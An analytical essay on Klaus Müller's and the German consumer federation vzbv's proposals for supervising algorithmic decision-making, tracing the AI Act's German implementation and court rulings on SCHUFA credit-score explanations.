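# Klaus Müller and the Federation of German Consumer Organisations on algorithms and AI, 2014–2022

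## Müller's case for supervising algorithms

Klaus Müller is a German economist and Green politician. As head of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, vzbv), he argued that the state should be able to inspect the algorithms that companies and public authorities use to make decisions about people. He now runs the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways. The agency also oversees AI in Germany, as it announced in July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

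vzbv is the umbrella body for Germany's 16 consumer advice centres and more than 30 other associations. By its own account, vzbv writes position papers for legislators, monitors markets and starts around 300 legal proceedings a year, with federal funding of about 11.9 million euros in 2025. Müller took over on 1 May 2014. Before that, according to vzbv's *Lebenslauf Klaus Müller* (2021), he had sat in the federal parliament from 1998 to 2000, served as environment minister of Schleswig-Holstein until 2005 and led the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia for eight years. He left in February 2022, as vzbv (2022) records, and Bundesnetzagentur (2022) announced his start as its president on 1 March. The agency's advisory board proposed on 23 November 2026 to keep him until February 2032; taz's *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026) describes the government's consent as a formality.

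### What Müller wanted to regulate

Müller (2017) set out his position in *Algorithmen transparent gestalten*, his opening speech at a vzbv conference in Berlin on 7 December 2017. Strictly speaking, he said, an algorithm is only a fixed instruction, such as the road traffic code, that people can follow without a computer. He was concerned with algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the whole process in which the algorithm is one part. Developers train the algorithm on data, and humans set the goal it optimises for. The process uses criteria to sort people into categories. The output may be a recommendation, such as the credit score a bank clerk sees on a screen, or the decision itself, as in the French system for allocating university places.

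vzbv's theses paper *Algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2017), published the same day, takes a similar definition from a study by Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner. Their definition covers everything from collecting and analysing data to making the decision or recommendation. Müller's definition gives more weight to the people who choose the goal. He insisted that algorithms do not fall from the sky, and that the people who program them have their own values and interests.

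This difference in wording changes what a company would have to show. A firm could publish all its code and reveal very little, since the fault may lie in the data or the goal. vzbv's *Keine Diskriminierung durch Blackbox Algorithmen* (2017) reports a related point that Sebastian Stiller of the University of Braunschweig made at the conference. He said that people can usually state an algorithm's criterion and debate whether it is the right one, and that the mathematics behind it is intimidating but irrelevant to that debate.

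Müller used hiring as an example. A company wants to find applicants who are likely to stay for a long time and do well, so it lets an algorithm learn from its past personnel records. Suppose the company has tended to promote men. The records then show men succeeding, and the algorithm may learn to screen out women systematically. The bias comes from the data, because "success" in those records partly means "promoted by managers who preferred men". This can happen even though nobody has written a rule against women and any employer might have the same goal.

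Müller argued that an automated process can reproduce one bias across hundreds of thousands of people, far more than a prejudiced manager could affect. How far that happens depends on how many employers use the same system, and vzbv's theses paper concedes that a variety of systems reduces the danger. It also concedes that fixed criteria can make decisions more consistent and reduce human error. Few large employers were using such tools at the time. vzbv's December 2018 fact sheet, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, cites a survey in which 6 percent of Germany's thousand largest companies used digital selection systems and another 13 percent planned to. The hiring case explains the mechanism well, but it was hypothetical and so doesn't show how often the mechanism operates.

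### The law around the argument

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that has governed the processing of personal data since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law permits such decisions, people have the right to state their view, contest the result and have a human step in. Müller thought Article 22 was too narrow because it doesn't apply when a clerk makes the final decision, even if the clerk usually follows the algorithm's recommendation.

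In the 2017 speech, Müller also welcomed a plan from the recently failed coalition talks to set up an expert commission. The next German government appointed a Data Ethics Commission and gave vzbv a seat on it. The commission reported on data and algorithmic systems in October 2019. Its proposals for algorithmic systems included transparency duties, quality requirements and official checks.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, the German bill to implement it. The act places special duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, and further rules, including transparency requirements for certain systems, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere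 Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

### The argument from trust

The speech mostly appealed to fairness and self-determination. A year later Müller (2018), in *No Acceptance Without Control*, gave businesses a reason of their own to want supervision. The argument goes like this:

1. Most consumers see more risks than opportunities in AI and ADM.
2. Their distrust is justified.
3. People will not accept a technology they distrust, and companies and public authorities will then struggle to use it.
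4. Transparency and control are what create trust.

In Müller's view, supervision therefore also serves business, and critics who block it are holding back the technology they want to promote. vzbv (2020) still made this argument in its comments on the Data Ethics Commission's proposals. It attributed much of the distrust of algorithms to outsiders being unable to tell whether a system obeys the law, and predicted that the commission's rules would increase trust and therefore acceptance.

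Müller supported the first step with a survey that vzbv had commissioned from the polling company Civey, which ran 20 online polls between 24 November and 3 December 2017. Civey's *Verbrauchereinstellungen und Erwartungen zu algorithmenbasierten Entscheidungsprozessen* (2017) gives a sample of 5,000 eligible voters for each question. Müller reported in the speech that two thirds of respondents thought it more of a risk when companies or state bodies let algorithms make decisions automatically. Eighty percent said that firms which make such decisions about them must disclose their data and criteria. Over 75 percent (vzbv elsewhere gives 77) wanted the state to be able to check whether automated decisions are lawful, and the rest split fairly evenly between "no", "undecided" and "don't know".

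These figures may be skewed by who answered and how the questions were worded. Civey places its polls on a network of more than 15,000 websites, where anyone can vote, then draws a quota sample from registered participants and weights the answers. Weighting can correct for age or party preference but may not correct for who chooses to answer a poll about algorithms. Civey also used vzbv's own theses as the starting point for the questions. In the fact sheet, 75 percent see automated decisions about consumers as a danger if the data and principles are unclear, a position that few people seem likely to reject.

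Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, got a more positive result when it surveyed 1,008 people in early 2018. In that survey, 55 percent saw AI as an opportunity and 41 percent as a danger. The two results can both be right, since Bitkom asked about AI in general and Civey about automated decisions by companies and the state. In a survey on algorithm-based decisions commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, only 18 percent saw more opportunities than risks, according to vzbv's fact sheet. People seem to object less to AI in general than to algorithms making decisions about them.

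In another poll of 1,008 people, Bitkom found that 48 percent were not interested in how an AI makes decisions from personal data, while 45 percent would want to know the rules. Yet 80 percent of respondents to the Civey survey said disclosure should be mandatory for firms. These findings are probably compatible, because someone can want the law to force disclosure without planning to read what a company discloses. If so, the survey supports Müller's demand for expert inspection better than his demand for information aimed at each consumer.

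### Justified distrust and misplaced trust

The second step of the argument depends on harm, which none of these polls measures. Müller offered four examples. Booking platforms rank hotels partly by the commission each hotel pays, while appearing neutral. Online shops hold enough data to adjust prices to the individual customer. Lenders and insurers can profile people and charge some groups higher interest or premiums. And if a hacker gets into a smart home through a badly secured device, it is practically impossible for the owner to prove a defect, so it is unclear who is liable. Müller presented the hotel rankings as fact, but for loans and insurance he wrote about what can happen and about "potential for damage". The examples make suspicion reasonable, but he gave no figures for how many people lose money or how much, so they don't show how widespread the problem is.

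The hotel example is also a little odd in an essay about distrust, because the guest whom the ranking misleads is the one who trusted it. Much the same happens to Lisa, an invented journalist in vzbv's fact sheet. Her digital assistant puts expensive fitness trackers in red and pink at the top of its list. She wonders whether they are really the best choice, but follows the recommendation because the assistant knows her tastes.

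Experts can also trust algorithms too readily. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Was die Deutschen über Algorithmen denken* illustrates how efficient algorithms are with Australian software that checked 20,000 welfare payments a week, a job that takes humans a year. The description fits the scheme that later became notorious as Robodebt, which sent welfare recipients demands for debts many of them did not owe. An Australian royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as unfair and illegal.

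Consumers are better off when they trust only the systems that deserve it, so more trust is not always good for them. A policy aimed only at increasing trust could be limited to a reassuring seal. Müller went further and asked for audits, a right to have a human review a decision, disclosure duties, changes to liability law, research into explainable AI and a public debate about ethics. The harms he lists would justify most of these demands even if no consumer in Germany were worried about algorithms.

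### The precedent of high-frequency trading

Müller pointed to the stock exchange to show that supervision is feasible. In high-frequency trading, computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and German law already regulated this strictly. Under the rules set out in the theses paper, a firm needs permission to operate such a system. It must label the orders that an algorithm generates, document changes to the algorithm, and have system and risk controls. The authority that supervises the exchange may inspect the algorithm and prohibit a trading strategy to prevent abuse, such as sending and canceling huge volumes of orders to slow the exchange down or to fake supply and demand.

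Legislators had already given an authority the right to inspect a private firm's algorithm and to stop the firm from using it, which answers the objection that nobody can supervise algorithms.

The supervision of algorithmic trading carries over to consumer markets less easily. Seyfert's essay on the regulation of algorithms is titled *Codes, Strategien, Verhalten* (codes, strategies, behaviour), and behaviour is unusually easy to observe on an exchange. Every order arrives at the same place with a label, and the supervisor has a fair idea of what manipulation looks like. There is no such common record of a bank's loan refusals or a shop's individual prices, and each customer sees only one result. To discover that a lender treats a group of people worse, someone has to gather many results and compare applicants who are alike in other respects. Traders are also specialised firms that need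 permission to operate, whereas almost any business can buy an ADM system.

Müller saw part of the difficulty. He told the conference that even experts would learn very little from raw program code, and he asked for technical standards that would make decisions traceable from the design stage on. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, added at the same event that people need to know different things about a care robot and a credit score. A supervisor of consumer algorithms would deal with dozens of kinds of activity, compared with one for an exchange supervisor.

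The essay relies on exchange supervision most heavily to show that control creates trust, but the precedent is weakest on this point. Müller calls the supervision a success, but he cites no fall in market abuse and no evidence that the public trusts high-frequency trading more because an authority can inspect it. His claim about trust is plausible, but the example shows only that the trading is supervised.

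### Use without trust

The third step in Müller's argument, from distrust to rejection, has held up least well. "Without trust on the consumer side, there can be no progress," he wrote in 2018. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, four in five people in Germany use generative AI, according to freenet's *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026). Lagozinski (2026), in *Unser neuer Alltag mit KI*, names the technical inspection association TÜV as the source of the study. A survey for the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, reported in *Medienstudie 2026* (2026), puts the figure lower, at almost 60 percent, but that is still a majority. Ipsos (2026) summarises the German results of its own survey by saying that most people use AI but do not trust it, which is not what one would expect from Müller's argument.

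I doubt the argument can be defended by saying that Müller did not have chatbots in mind. The distinction is fair, since people choose to open ChatGPT and can ignore what it tells them, but do not choose the formula a bank uses to score them.

A borrower who distrusts credit scoring still needs the loan and will accept being scored, so the bank loses little business by being opaque. When people cannot opt out, their distrust puts hardly any pressure on companies, and the case for state supervision has to be based on harm and rights.

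The public wish for control has lasted better. In Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), 92 percent of respondents want an emergency off switch for all AI systems, although a majority sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. An off switch is very different from an audit of loan decisions, but people evidently can use AI, expect good things from it and still want someone to control it. It is not yet clear whether supervision makes people in Germany trust AI more, since Müller's agency became the market surveillance authority for the AI Act only on 29 July 2026.

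## Which algorithms should be inspected, and by whom

No authority could inspect every program that makes a decision, and most such programs do no harm. In its May 2019 position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle*, vzbv proposed special rules only for "relevant" automated decision-making (ADM) systems. These are systems that have significant effects on society and the potential to harm individuals or society as a whole.

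### The two-step test

The first step is to decide whether to regulate a system at all. vzbv wanted the legislature to write a checklist and suggested these criteria:

- how strongly the system affects fundamental rights
- how much political and economic power its operator has
- how far consumers depend on it for access to a product, service or market
- how likely it is to discriminate
- how many people it affects

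The second step is to decide how strict the rules should be. The greater the potential harm, the further an authority may intrude, though vzbv would give operators credit for any steps already taken to reduce the risk.

vzbv attached no weights to these criteria and set no threshold. A spam filter can affect millions of people and still come out as low-risk, so numbers alone evidently don't make a system relevant. They seem to matter only when there is some other reason to expect harm. Two officials could easily disagree about the same system.

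To give companies more certainty, vzbv suggested that the legislature apply the checklist in advance and draw up lists of covered and exempt uses. The covered uses could include lending and insurance terms, where a wrong decision can threaten a person's livelihood, and self-driving cars and medical uses, where it can threaten life or health. Both lists would stay open-ended, so a company could not avoid regulation merely because the legislature had not foreseen its product.

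Lists go out of date, and a company may alter an exempt system or put it to a new use. vzbv therefore proposed that a system's provider or user be required to write an impact assessment if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the system posed a risk. The result could move the system into the relevant category. Data protection law and the rules on hazardous chemicals already impose similar duties.

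The requirement for suspicion is the weak point, because vzbv did not specify who must have it or who decides whether it is reasonable. The company under suspicion would also write the assessment itself. People notice when a filter loses their mail but are much less likely to notice when a shop charges their neighbours less, so a harmful pricing tool could stay on the exempt list for a long time.

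Providers of relevant systems would have to publish a fuller assessment in a public register. It would cover the training data, the goal the system optimises for and its error rates, including those for particular groups. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for some data processing, but vzbv considered that assessment too narrow because it covers data protection but not risks to property and physical safety.

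### Four cases

vzbv tried the test on four kinds of system. The easiest was the computer opponent in a game, such as AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. vzbv expected little harm from these opponents and wanted no duties for them, not even a label telling players that they face a machine.

vzbv also considered spam filters low-risk. A provider whose filter discards real messages will lose users, so it has good reason to fix the problem without state intervention. vzbv saw no need for routine inspection or for explanations of how the filter works. If there were grounds to suspect that a filter was discarding urgent mail and causing damage, an authority might be justified in examining it.

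Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri were a medium risk. An assistant that steers people towards slightly more expensive sellers costs each of them little, but the total can be large. Competition is also a weaker check than with spam filters. Users have spent time training the assistant, and it may be tied to their phone's operating system, so they may stay with it even if it serves them badly. vzbv wanted providers to label the assistant as a machine, inform users, publish an impact assessment, keep records and offer an interface that an authority could use to run tests. It considered prior approval unnecessary and impractical for such a varied product, except in sensitive uses such as health advice.

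vzbv considered care robots high-risk because they can mix up medicines or injure the person they are lifting. They also collect intimate data through cameras and microphones. vzbv wanted strict approval before sale, uniform EU standards, an impact assessment published in advance, and the same labelling, information and testing as for voice assistants. Most care robots on the market at the time came under general product safety law, which left manufacturers to check their own products. That law required an emergency stop, but vzbv pointed out that a confused patient might press it while the robot was carrying someone.

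The cases are useful mainly because they contrast the filter with the assistant. Both reach huge numbers of people, but dissatisfied customers can put pressure on only one of them. Hiring and lending would have been harder test cases. vzbv listed lending among the uses that might always need an individual risk check or even prior approval, but did not choose between the two.

### What inspectors would do

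The least intrusive method is to test a system from outside. The authority feeds in data through an interface and studies what comes out, without looking at the code. If it suspects that a shop charges women more, it could submit thousands of invented customers in pairs that differ only by sex, then compare the prices.

This test can miss the problem if the shop's system never receives the customer's sex, because both members of every pair will then get the same price. Women who shop there may still pay more, because men and women tend to buy different things and, as vzbv noted, a company can use buying patterns to infer what each group is willing to pay. To detect this, the authority needs records of actual customers and the prices they were offered. vzbv therefore asked for access to the finished model and to its real inputs and outputs.

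For riskier systems, inspectors could also examine the training data and check the operator's reported error rates. For still riskier systems, they could audit the code to reconstruct how the system learned. vzbv wanted any code given to inspectors to work and to be documented well enough for them to judge it. It also conceded that inspectors can't always tell from a test result whether a system is faulty, and asked for standards on how much weight such results should carry as evidence.

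vzbv was less clear about when these powers would apply. In the paper's summary it wanted authorities always to be able to examine ADM systems in full. In the detailed proposals, the lower risk classes might face only tests from outside. The two passages are compatible if the authority always holds the full power but uses it sparingly, though a company would probably want that in writing.

Companies often object that inspection exposes trade secrets. vzbv replied that officials already have a duty of confidentiality, so showing them a system does not make it public. Outside experts could examine the system under the same duty, in a closed procedure like those used in patent disputes. This answers the objection to inspection fairly well, but it doesn't address a company's objection to publishing its impact assessment.

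An authority that found a breach would first order the operator to correct the data or the criteria. If the operator did not, it would have to withdraw at least the unlawful parts of the system. The authority would ban the whole system only as a last resort.

### The commissioned reports and the Data Ethics Commission

Much of this scheme came from two reports that vzbv had commissioned in 2018. In *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, the lawyer Martini (2019) rejected a single rule for all algorithms because it would be easy to apply but would not account for the differences between them. vzbv cited Martini for the criteria, the two lists, the broader impact assessment and the technical unit that would support existing authorities. Most of the inspection methods came from the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft, including the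 outside tests and the idea that access should increase with risk.

The Data Ethics Commission's report graded systems by how likely and how severe the harm would be, on five levels of "criticality":

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm need no special measures.
2. Systems with some potential for harm may face transparency duties, a published risk assessment and checks after they enter use.
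3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm may also need approval in advance.
4. Systems with serious potential for harm may also need a live interface, so that an authority can monitor them continuously.
5. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm face a full or partial ban.

Both schemes exempt harmless software and tighten the rules as the risk grows. vzbv wanted every relevant system, including a medium-risk voice assistant, to have an interface that the authority could use whenever it wanted to run a test. The commission reserved its live interface, which would run continuously, for level four.

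Müller represented vzbv on the commission, and the title page of Martini's report confirms that Martini was also a member. That overlap may help explain the resemblance, but it doesn't show that vzbv's paper shaped the commission's report. Martini could also have drawn on the commission's meetings in his work for vzbv, and risk-based regulation was already common in other fields.

Bitkom objected that the commission's proposals went too far. A small company might well agree, since level two alone could bring publication duties and audits. But most everyday software would stay at level one, and Martini had advised vzbv to limit the burden on smaller firms and charities to what was necessary. A company would still have to work out its product's level before it could know that it had no duties, and neither scheme drew the line precisely enough to make that easy.

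### Outside checks under the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, vzbv wanted an outside body to assess every high-risk system. This went further than its 2019 position, which called for approval or a prior check by an authority only in especially sensitive fields, and for the law to allow compulsory certification in especially risky ones.

The adopted act mostly relies on companies to check themselves. For the sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. The exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has followed recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices needs an outside assessor if the law for that product requires one. The German law that the Bundestag passed therefore covers the approval of outside assessors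 only for products and biometrics.

A company assessing its own product has an incentive to approve it so that it can be sold. But outside assessment protects consumers only if someone also supervises the assessors. In its care robot case, vzbv complained that makers of medical devices, who already needed an outside assessor for riskier products, could seek out the most lenient one.

vzbv also wanted civil society groups to have a right to request audits. The act gives them something weaker. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the act, but a complaint does not oblige it to audit the system. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights have a stronger position, because they can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents don't settle the matter. Germany's list of these bodies includes the Federal Anti-Discrimination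 Agency, according to vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025). In 2019 vzbv had pointed out that this agency had no power to inspect algorithms or enforce the law against them. It can now at least ask another authority to test them.

The act comes closer to vzbv's wishes on what inspectors may see. Authorities can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system, remotely if appropriate. They get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. These steps are close to those vzbv proposed, but they apply only to systems that the act classes as high-risk.

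German law also allows authorities to use programming interfaces for remote inspections and bring in outside helpers for technical work. A provider that withholds documents or logs the act requires it to hand over faces a German fine of only up to 50,000 euros, although the act itself sets far higher fines for breaches of its main duties.

### Who supervises in Germany

In 2019 vzbv wanted existing authorities to keep supervising algorithms in their own fields. It opposed a single authority for all algorithms because judging a system's risks takes knowledge of the business in which it operates. A new technical unit would supply the expertise in algorithms that the existing authorities lacked. The Data Ethics Commission likewise recommended a national centre of competence to support them. vzbv noted, however, that no authority had overall responsibility for voice assistants, for example, and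 asked the legislature to reorganise supervision where such gaps existed.

Germany missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for choosing its AI supervisors. The government did not publish a draft law until that September. The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, and it entered into force on 29 July, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

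ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) describes Müller's agency as the central supervisor. "Default supervisor" would be more exact. Under the law, the Federal Network Agency is responsible unless another authority is. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. Product safety authorities keep the AI in their products, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies. A hiring tool used by a private company therefore goes to the Federal Network Agency, while a bank's lending model goes to BaFin.

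The agency also has a centre that advises the other authorities on difficult cases when they ask. This arrangement is close to what vzbv wanted in 2019, except that one agency now both fills the gaps and provides the technical support. It fills gaps only for breaches of the AI Act, so it can't take on every unfair price or misleading recommendation.

As the agency's president, Müller also chairs the independent chamber that supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. Its other two members are the agency's vice-presidents. Müller had wanted public authorities to be supervised as well as companies, but other parts of the law are more lenient toward the state. Supervisory authorities cannot fine public bodies, and if the agency suspects that a federal tax authority has broken the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If they can't agree in time, the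 ministry takes over the case and may end up judging its own administration.

### vzbv's complaints about the new system

vzbv criticised the plans in October 2025 and again in March 2026, when its expert Miika Blinn gave evidence to the Bundestag. Müller had left by then, so these are the federation's views and not Müller's.

People can send complaints to the Federal Network Agency, which forwards them to the responsible authority. vzbv feared that consumers would then be sent from office to office, and wanted the agency's portal to remain their point of contact throughout. The problem is partly a result of the model vzbv itself had preferred, since a system with many specialised authorities will often have to pass complaints on. The adopted law only requires the agency to tell people where their complaint has gone.

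vzbv had more success with the portal itself. The government had deleted a requirement that it be easy to find and use, leaving only rules on accessibility for disabled people. Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, asked for the old wording back, and the law that the Bundestag adopted contains it almost word for word.

vzbv also wanted an independent advisory board at the agency, with members from research, civil society and business. It had asked for consumer representatives on such boards in 2019. The board could raise problems on its own initiative, publish opinions and demand information from the authorities. vzbv argued that companies would meet the supervisors regularly anyway, for instance when they tried out new systems under official guidance, while consumers had no comparable access. The law sets up no such board alongside the authorities it names.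 It requires the agency's centre to involve civil society, unions, business and researchers "appropriately" and regularly, which Blinn had criticised as so vague that one hearing a year might satisfy it.

The most practical objection was that the government's bill cut the Federal Network Agency's posts for AI work from the 129 originally planned to 43. Blinn called the cut incomprehensible and asked parliament to correct it. Inspectors need time and technical skill to test a model or examine its training data, and the agency also has to handle complaints, advise other authorities and help companies comply.

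## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Müller and vzbv also wanted rights for individuals, because a rejected applicant does not learn the reason from an official inspection of the lender's model. Their main example was credit scoring, which gives people a number that predicts whether they will repay. SCHUFA, a private company, supplies such scores to businesses in Germany. According to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, these scores can determine whether someone gets a loan, a flat or an everyday contract.

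### From notice to human review

vzbv asked for four things, which a loan application can illustrate:

- notice, so that the applicant knows a computer is scoring the application
- general information about how the system works, such as the kinds of data it uses
- an explanation of this applicant's own result
- a review by a human who can change the result

Müller said in 2017 that knowing an algorithm was judging him would not get him any further, but people can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Dreyer and Schulz's *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (2018), a report on the GDPR for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, opens with the case of Kyle Behm, a student with bipolar disorder. Several retailers turned him down for temporary jobs despite his excellent references. He learned only through a friend who worked at one of the companies that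 a psychological test in the online application had screened him out.

vzbv wanted companies to give notice at the start of any contact with a relevant system, even one that only prepares a decision for a human. General information would help people choose whether to use a service, but it can be accurate and still leave a rejected applicant guessing. For the individual explanation, vzbv therefore asked in 2019 for the applicant's own data and the weight of each item. vzbv's *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) added the source of the data, the goal the system optimises for, and measures of its accuracy and fairness.

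An explanation alone doesn't reverse a refusal of credit, so someone at the bank must have the authority to act if the applicant shows that an entry is wrong.

### A loan refused for want of income

In his 2017 speech, Müller took up researchers' idea of a "digital package leaflet", modelled on the sheet that comes with medicines. From it, an applicant might learn that the bank refused the loan because their annual income was below 35,000 euros, and that with 40,000 euros they would have got the loan on certain terms. Müller left open whether this would be enough but thought it went in the right direction.

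A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. vzbv recommended the method in 2019, citing a paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. A bank can find such an explanation by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, so the method works even for a neural network that nobody can describe in plain language.

The applicant learns that income mattered and what income would have been enough. She can correct a wrong figure or apply again after a pay rise. She does not learn what would happen if she earned 37,000 euros. She might get the same loan at a higher rate or be refused again.

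A true explanation can still leave an error in the applicant's data undetected. Suppose a bank gives one point for every 1,000 euros of income, subtracts six points for an existing loan and lends to anyone with at least 34 points. An applicant who earns 34,000 euros and has one loan on record gets 28 points. The bank could correctly tell her that she would have qualified with an income of 40,000 euros. But she would also have qualified without the loan. If she paid it off years ago and the record is out of date, a letter about her income gives her no reason to look for the error. A list of her data and their weights, which vzbv also wanted, would reveal it.

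Even the full list of criteria would not show whether they are fair. vzbv wanted people to be able to check whether a correlation makes sense in their own case. For example, a model might treat frequent moves as a sign of financial trouble when the applicant moved because her employer kept transferring her. Income has a more obvious link to repayment, but an income threshold will still exclude more part-time workers, and therefore more women. No applicant can see that pattern from her own letter, which is one reason vzbv also wanted inspections.

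### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Credit agencies object that their formulas are trade secrets. vzbv replied in 2021 that it was asking only for information to which consumers have a legitimate right, not for trade secrets. That doesn't resolve much, because the weights may be what an agency wants to hide, and a competitor who collected enough detailed explanations could reconstruct the formula. The objection is stronger against vzbv's demand for weights than against Müller's leaflet, which would reveal far less.

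Applicants might also game the score. Someone who learns that an old bank account earns points can keep an unused one open, which makes the score less accurate because they are no more likely to repay. But if people who learn the criteria start paying their bills on time, the lender benefits. The risk of gaming is a better reason to choose criteria that are hard to fake than to keep the criteria secret.

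On cost, vzbv argued that providers would have to produce much of the information anyway for the AI Act's conformity assessment. This is true of accuracy figures, but the assessment doesn't include a letter to each rejected customer. A company can automate such letters, whereas every human review takes an employee's time. vzbv expected companies to benefit from some of the effort because customers who see their data can point out errors.

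### When a clerk makes the final decision

Müller thought the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR excluded credit scoring, because a clerk formally makes the decision. A bank could therefore avoid the article's safeguards by employing someone who changes almost none of the results.

vzbv was more cautious in 2019 and called the law unclear. The EU's data protection authorities had already said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. vzbv believed that most bank clerks fail this test. Dreyer and Schulz saw the same difficulty well beyond banking, since people often carry out a computer's recommendation without questioning it and may not even notice that they are doing so.

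vzbv proposed extending Article 22 to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. This would cover the clerk who follows the score as a matter of routine. It would also start arguments about where routine ends, for instance at a bank whose clerks overrule one score in ten, and vzbv suggested no threshold.

vzbv also wanted quality rules for all predominantly automated decisions. A company would have to use relevant data and a recognised statistical method, and be able to show scientifically that its predictions are valid and reliable. For credit scores, part of the test is that among people given a 95 percent chance of repaying, about 95 in 100 should repay. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already set similar rules for credit scores, requiring demonstrably relevant data and a scientifically recognised method.

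SCHUFA's method assumes that people will behave like others with similar characteristics. Even if this is right on average, a valid score can still misjudge a particular applicant.

### What the European court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of the gap in December 2023. The case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

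The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU wanted to prevent a loophole in which SCHUFA doesn't have to explain anything because it didn't make the decision, and the bank doesn't have to because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

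This achieves much of what Müller wanted in a different way. The word "solely" stays in the law, but the decision now counts as made before the clerk sees the application. Such scoring is unlawful unless the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law allows it. A law that allows it must provide for human review and contain safeguards close to vzbv's quality rules, including appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. The German court seriously doubted that Section 31 was a sufficient basis, because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. A government bill to replace Section 31 lapsed after the coalition collapsed in 2024.

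The ruling is narrower than vzbv's term "predominantly" because it dealt with a score that one company passes to another. Its implications are less clear when an employer's software ranks applicants for the employer's own recruiters.

In February 2025 the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the agency also had to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

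The CJEU's requirements differ from that list. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to Müller's leaflet. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law must not bar access in every case involving a trade secret.

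German courts have disagreed about how much people can demand. The Regional Court of Bayreuth, in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), granted an explanation of which data affect the score, how, and with what weight, which is almost exactly what vzbv had asked for. But in the case behind OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), a lower court had dismissed a similar claim, ruling that creating the scores did not breach Article 22.

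The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has since made consumers' position less certain. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had granted broad rights to information from SCHUFA. At a hearing in June 2026, according to ad-hocnews, the federal judges leaned towards the view that SCHUFA owes comprehensive information only where there is an automated decision, and that calculating a score is not necessarily one. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that on 21 October the federal court overturned the Dresden rulings and sent four cases back. If the final judgment rests on the same view, people may have to show how a bank used their score before SCHUFA has to explain it, and few customers could find that out.

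For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may help more. From 20 November 2026, member states must give consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing. This covers more cases than a rule limited to "predominantly" automated decisions would. But the duty falls on the lender, who may know little about how SCHUFA calculated the score.

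### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA had meanwhile become more open about its main score. Slides from a conference talk by Blasek (2025) show that people could previously learn the general method, such as "logistic regression", but not which of their data counted or how much. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse 2026), SCHUFA introduced a score in March 2026 with 12 criteria instead of around 100, and consumers are supposed to be able to follow the calculation.

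This is a gain, because an applicant who can recalculate her score can spot the out-of-date loan that a letter about her income would not have shown. The change also weakens the objections about secrecy and gaming, since SCHUFA was evidently willing to reveal the criteria of its main product.

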